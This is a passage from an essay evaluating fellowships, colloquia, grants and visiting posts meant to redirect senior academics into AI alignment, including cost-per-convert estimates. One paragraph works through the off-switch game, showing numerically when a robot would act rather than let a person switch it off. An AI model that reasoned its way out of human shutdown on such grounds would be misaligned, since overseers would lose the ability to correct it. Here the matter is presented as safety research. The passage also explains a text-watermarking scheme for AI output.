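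Thornley is harder to classify. According to the Open-Oxford-Cambridge DTP, which supports doctoral students, he was already a scholar at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute as a student and was interested in longtermism. This is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Many longtermists worry about AI, so moving to the subject was a smaller change for him than for a logician. After the fellowship, Thornley wrote that his work had mostly been about future generations and would now "mostly be about AI". By spring 2025 he was leading projects on decision theory for artificial agents for FIG, a part-time research program.

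That leaves Goldstein, Gallow, Laskowski and D'Alessandro, who had established work in other areas and apparently no earlier research on AI. Goldstein's change of field is the clearest. In 2023 he was still publishing on attitude verbs and intention, according to the Australian Catholic University. Forethought's *Simon Goldstein* now describes philosophical logic as his focus "before working on AI". Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* lists AI safety first among his subjects, then epistemology and the philosophy of language, so he may not have given up his old work entirely.

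The other three changes may be smaller. MINT's *Nick Laskowski* describes him as working mainly in moral and social philosophy, with several AI projects. Gallow's current interests are in the overlap between AI and rational choice, and he already knew the latter. These biographies list interests, not how much research time each one gets, and most are undated. An evaluator would have to count each person's papers from late 2026 onward to show that a change lasted.

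Goldstein and Gallow also had less to return to than most visitors. Both worked at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, described as "the late Dianoia Institute" in MINT's *J. Dimitri Gallow*. Goldstein moved to Hong Kong. A philosopher who has to find a new job anyway can present a new research program to employers rather than resume the old one in the same department. Gallow, Laskowski and D'Alessandro all became research affiliates of MINT, which let them stay in contact with others working on AI.

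Some of the four might have moved anyway. The center announced the fellowship in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in late November that year, about a month before the fellows started. Over the next three years, many philosophers without a fellowship began writing about language models. The applicants the center rejected would make a good comparison group, since they too were interested before ChatGPT.

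If the program gets credit for all four, each change cost between $180,000 for stipends alone and $358,000 for the whole grant. If one of the four would have moved anyway, the range is $240,000 to $478,000. These costs are similar to those in the invented KITP example, although the stipends here also replaced salaries. The fellowship is almost no evidence about senior people alone. Only one associate professor came, and that person changed subject, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3 to 100 percent.

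The organizers hoped to repeat the program if it went well, but there seems to have been no second philosophy fellowship. The center has since run a shorter fellowship on AI and society for academics in law, economics, international relations and related fields. It brought Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, to San Francisco for three months, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian*. A professor can arrange three months away more easily than eight. However, Turner had trained university staff in AI earlier that year, and his research at the center was to be on governance rather than alignment.

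### Three weeks in Berkeley

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) attracted more established computer scientists in 2016, but for much shorter visits. It held a colloquium series at its Berkeley offices with the Future of Humanity Institute from May 27 to June 17. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes a free event with meals and, for some participants, hotel rooms and travel money. Talks ran from Wednesday to Friday, small-group workshops were mostly at weekends, and Mondays and Tuesdays were largely unscheduled.

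MIRI's 2016 summer program had the form of a short thematic program, but most participants evidently did not stay long, and they could attend a single talk or workshop, or only part of one. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports more than 50 attendees from 25 institutions, with an average of 15 present on days with a talk or workshop. Over the 16 such days, that makes about 240 attendee-days, or fewer than five per person. Some people may have stayed for the open days as well, but the typical visit was closer in length to a conference than to a month at KITP.

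MIRI also designed the event for "safety-conscious AI scientists" who would share recent work. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who gave the opening talk, was already arguing that AI needed a fundamental reorientation toward provably beneficial systems. Alan Fern and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University had written a grant proposal on how AI systems can act safely in situations their designers did not foresee. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Stefano Ermon of Stanford spoke on neighboring subjects, Wellman on automated trading in financial markets and Ermon on probability calculations with guarantees of accuracy.

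A talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at Berkeley, shows how a safety question could become a problem in ordinary game theory. He asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person, who knows the action's true value and will stop it only if it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the person.

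The result depends on the robot's uncertainty about the action's value. If the robot is sure the action is worth 10 and expects the person to switch it off by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9, so the robot will prefer to act. An economist or computer scientist could work on this problem in an afternoon. MIRI reports that Hadfield-Menell's talk and Russell's related work led to a lot of discussion. Seven years later, Thornley was working on a version of the problem in San Francisco.

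The colloquium also started several collaborations. Participants built small test environments for AI safety and discussed whether interactive proofs could help a powerful AI system explain its reasons to people. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who had attended, Dario Amodei, who had contributed ideas for the test environments, and Geoffrey Irving proposed debate as a method for AI safety. The colloquium may not have led to this proposal, since all three had other opportunities to meet and Christiano already worked on alignment.

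Several younger speakers stayed in the field. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, co-founded MAISI ten years later. Both already worked in the field in 2016. For the senior visitors, a continuing affiliation is weak evidence that they worked on alignment. The *Our People* page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists Bart Selman of Cornell, who spoke at the colloquium, and gives his research interests as computational sustainability, reasoning, planning and links with statistical physics. An evaluator would have to check his papers to see whether any of his work was on alignment.

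Attendees told MIRI that the event needed more structure. The organizers planned to make future events shorter and more narrowly focused, like their earlier workshops. That format probably suited insiders, who wanted to exchange results, better than it suited newcomers.

### A conference and a grant in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute held an invitation-only Alignment Conference in London in October 2025 for theorists new to safety. Invitations let the organizers choose people by their methods, such as complexity theory or game theory, rather than by their record on alignment. This avoids the advantage that insiders usually have at thematic programs, though a conference lasts only a few days.

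The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which can fund follow-up work. It has reported more than 800 applications, 60 funded projects and £27 million in funding, so at most 7.5 percent of applications succeeded. If all the money went to these projects, each would receive £450,000 on average. That would be enough to host about 40 visitors at KITP for 36 days each, even if a pound were worth only a dollar. A grant of that size could also pay for a postdoc who knows the new field.

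It is unclear how many recipients had never worked on alignment before. The number of applications does not show this, because people already working on alignment also had good reason to apply. Reviewers may also have preferred them because they could point to earlier results. The institute could largely answer the question by publishing the year of each lead researcher's first alignment paper.

A complexity theorist might attend the London conference, win a grant and still be proving theorems about debate in 2029. The conference might have interested her in the problem, the grant might have paid her to work on something she already found interesting, or she might have needed both. The people most interested in alignment were probably more likely both to accept an invitation and to apply for money, so comparing grant holders who attended with those who did not would not separate the two effects.

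An experiment could measure the effects of the conference and the money separately by inviting theorists at random and independently choosing at random among proposals that reviewers consider equally good. Some people would then get only the conference, some only the money, some both and some neither. Because the institute controls both the invitations and the grants, it could try this in a later round.

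Any study of whether these grants change researchers' interests should look at what they choose to work on after the money runs out. A theorist with £450,000 for alignment will publish on alignment while the grant lasts, but the effect may fade afterwards, as it did with the health grants that Myers studied. Three years after a conference may be too early to check, because the theorist might still be spending the grant.

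### A workshop for people who agreed

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, held a workshop on guaranteed safe AI in April 2024. Unlike the London conference, it brought together people who already agreed on an approach. They wanted AI systems to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The guarantee would be built from three parts: a model of the world that predicts what an action would do, a precise statement of which results are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks that, if the model is right, the system's actions keep the risk of those results below a set limit.

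The group's joint paper appeared in May 2024, about a month after the workshop, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its many authors. Since it came out so soon, the group had probably agreed on much of the content beforehand. People with shared aims can skip the tutorials and argue about wording on the first day. This may have been more useful to the field than another set of introductory talks.

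The joint paper is weak evidence about whether such programs redirect senior scientists, because Bengio and Russell were already among the best-known academics working on AI safety. A funder who judged programs by papers per day would prefer FAR.AI's workshop to the London conference, even if the conference led ten theorists to start work on alignment and the workshop led none to do so. The paper could still help recruit people later, because it describes problems that specialists in formal verification can recognize as their own.

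### A professor at OpenAI

A host can also place a newcomer among its own staff, without organizing a program. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was known mainly for work on quantum computing. In 2022 he took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he later extended it by a second year. He kept his professorship, so he risked less than he would have by resigning.

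One of his projects was a hidden watermark for text written by a language model. The model gives each possible next word *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. For each of these words, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The system then picks the word with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ). For example, a word with *p* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.6 has a value of about 0.51. If the only other word has *p* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.8, its value is about 0.41, so the system picks the first.

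Over many random values of *r*, each word still comes up with its original probability. The chance that word *i* has a value below *x* is *x*^*p*ᵢ, and the chance that all the others do is *x*^(1−*p*ᵢ), since the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that word *i* has the largest value is therefore

∫₀¹ *p*ᵢ *x*^(*p*ᵢ−1) · *x*^(1−*p*ᵢ) d*x* = ∫₀¹ *p*ᵢ d*x* = *p*ᵢ

A reader notices nothing unusual, but someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen words' numbers are higher than chance would explain.

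The problem suited Aaronson because theoretical computer scientists have long studied numbers that look random but aren't. The method helps people identify AI-generated text, which is mainly useful against cheating, spam and propaganda, but it does not make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Like the probabilist's formula, this work fits an expert's skills very well but is peripheral to the new subject.

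After returning to Austin in 2024, Aaronson obtained a foundation grant to build a research group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. This is the top outcome on the ladder, but it followed a two-year stay rather than a ten-week one. OpenAI could also offer daily contact with the people building the models, which an institute cannot easily provide. But a company chooses visitors one at a time and may want their help with its own products. Nobody knows how many professors would accept such an offer, or how many of those would keep working on safety afterwards.

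### Why figures for younger fellows do not carry over

Most training programs in alignment are for people at the start of their careers, and they have far more participants than the programs for professors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says its fellowships have supported 446 researchers. In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. Dan Valentine of MATS says the fellows trained remotely for four weeks, did research in Berkeley for eight weeks, and could continue for another four months. Iliad runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to do mathematical research on alignment.

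These organizations can count how many former fellows still work on safety. The share may be high, but most fellows applied because they wanted to enter the field. If 80 percent of a program's fellows work on alignment three years later, and 70 percent of similar applicants who did not get a place do too, the program's effect is 10 percentage points. The effect is also 10 points in the earlier example of senior newcomers, where 15 percent stayed with the subject and 5 percent would have moved to it anyway. A funder who compared only the 80 percent with the 15 percent would conclude that the first program was over five times as effective.

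Staying in the field also means something different for new graduates and professors. A new graduate who gets a job at a safety organization will work on safety nearly all the time, but might leave the field because the job ended, without having lost interest. A professor who returns to a mathematics department can keep her post whether or not she ever thinks about alignment again. If she spends a third of her research time on it, she has made a large change, but a count of people employed in safety would not include her.

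Some fellowships recruit people to fill the organizer's own vacancies. In June 2016, MIRI co-ran a 16-day summer program for 14 people, who ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. MIRI considered such programs useful partly because it had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the previous year's. This is a sensible way to hire, but it depends on participants being free to take a job, and tenured professors usually aren't looking for one.

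PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into work on AI risk, is more relevant here because its fellows often have to change discipline. In 2023 it matched 18 fellows with 11 mentors from mid-June to mid-September, according to its *Retrospective*. The fellows joined reading groups, worked remotely for the first half and shared an office in Prague for the second. The format could suit a professor who can't leave home for three months. But a biologist who changes subject soon after a doctorate gives up much less than one with twenty years in the field.

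Organizers of senior programs could still borrow two features from these fellowships. PIBBSS had more than one mentor for every two fellows, so newcomers had an insider who expected to hear from them. MATS offers an extension that gives fellows time to finish their projects, whereas a visiting professor would by then have gone home with the work unfinished. A trial with professors could test both features if it measured what share of their later work was on alignment.
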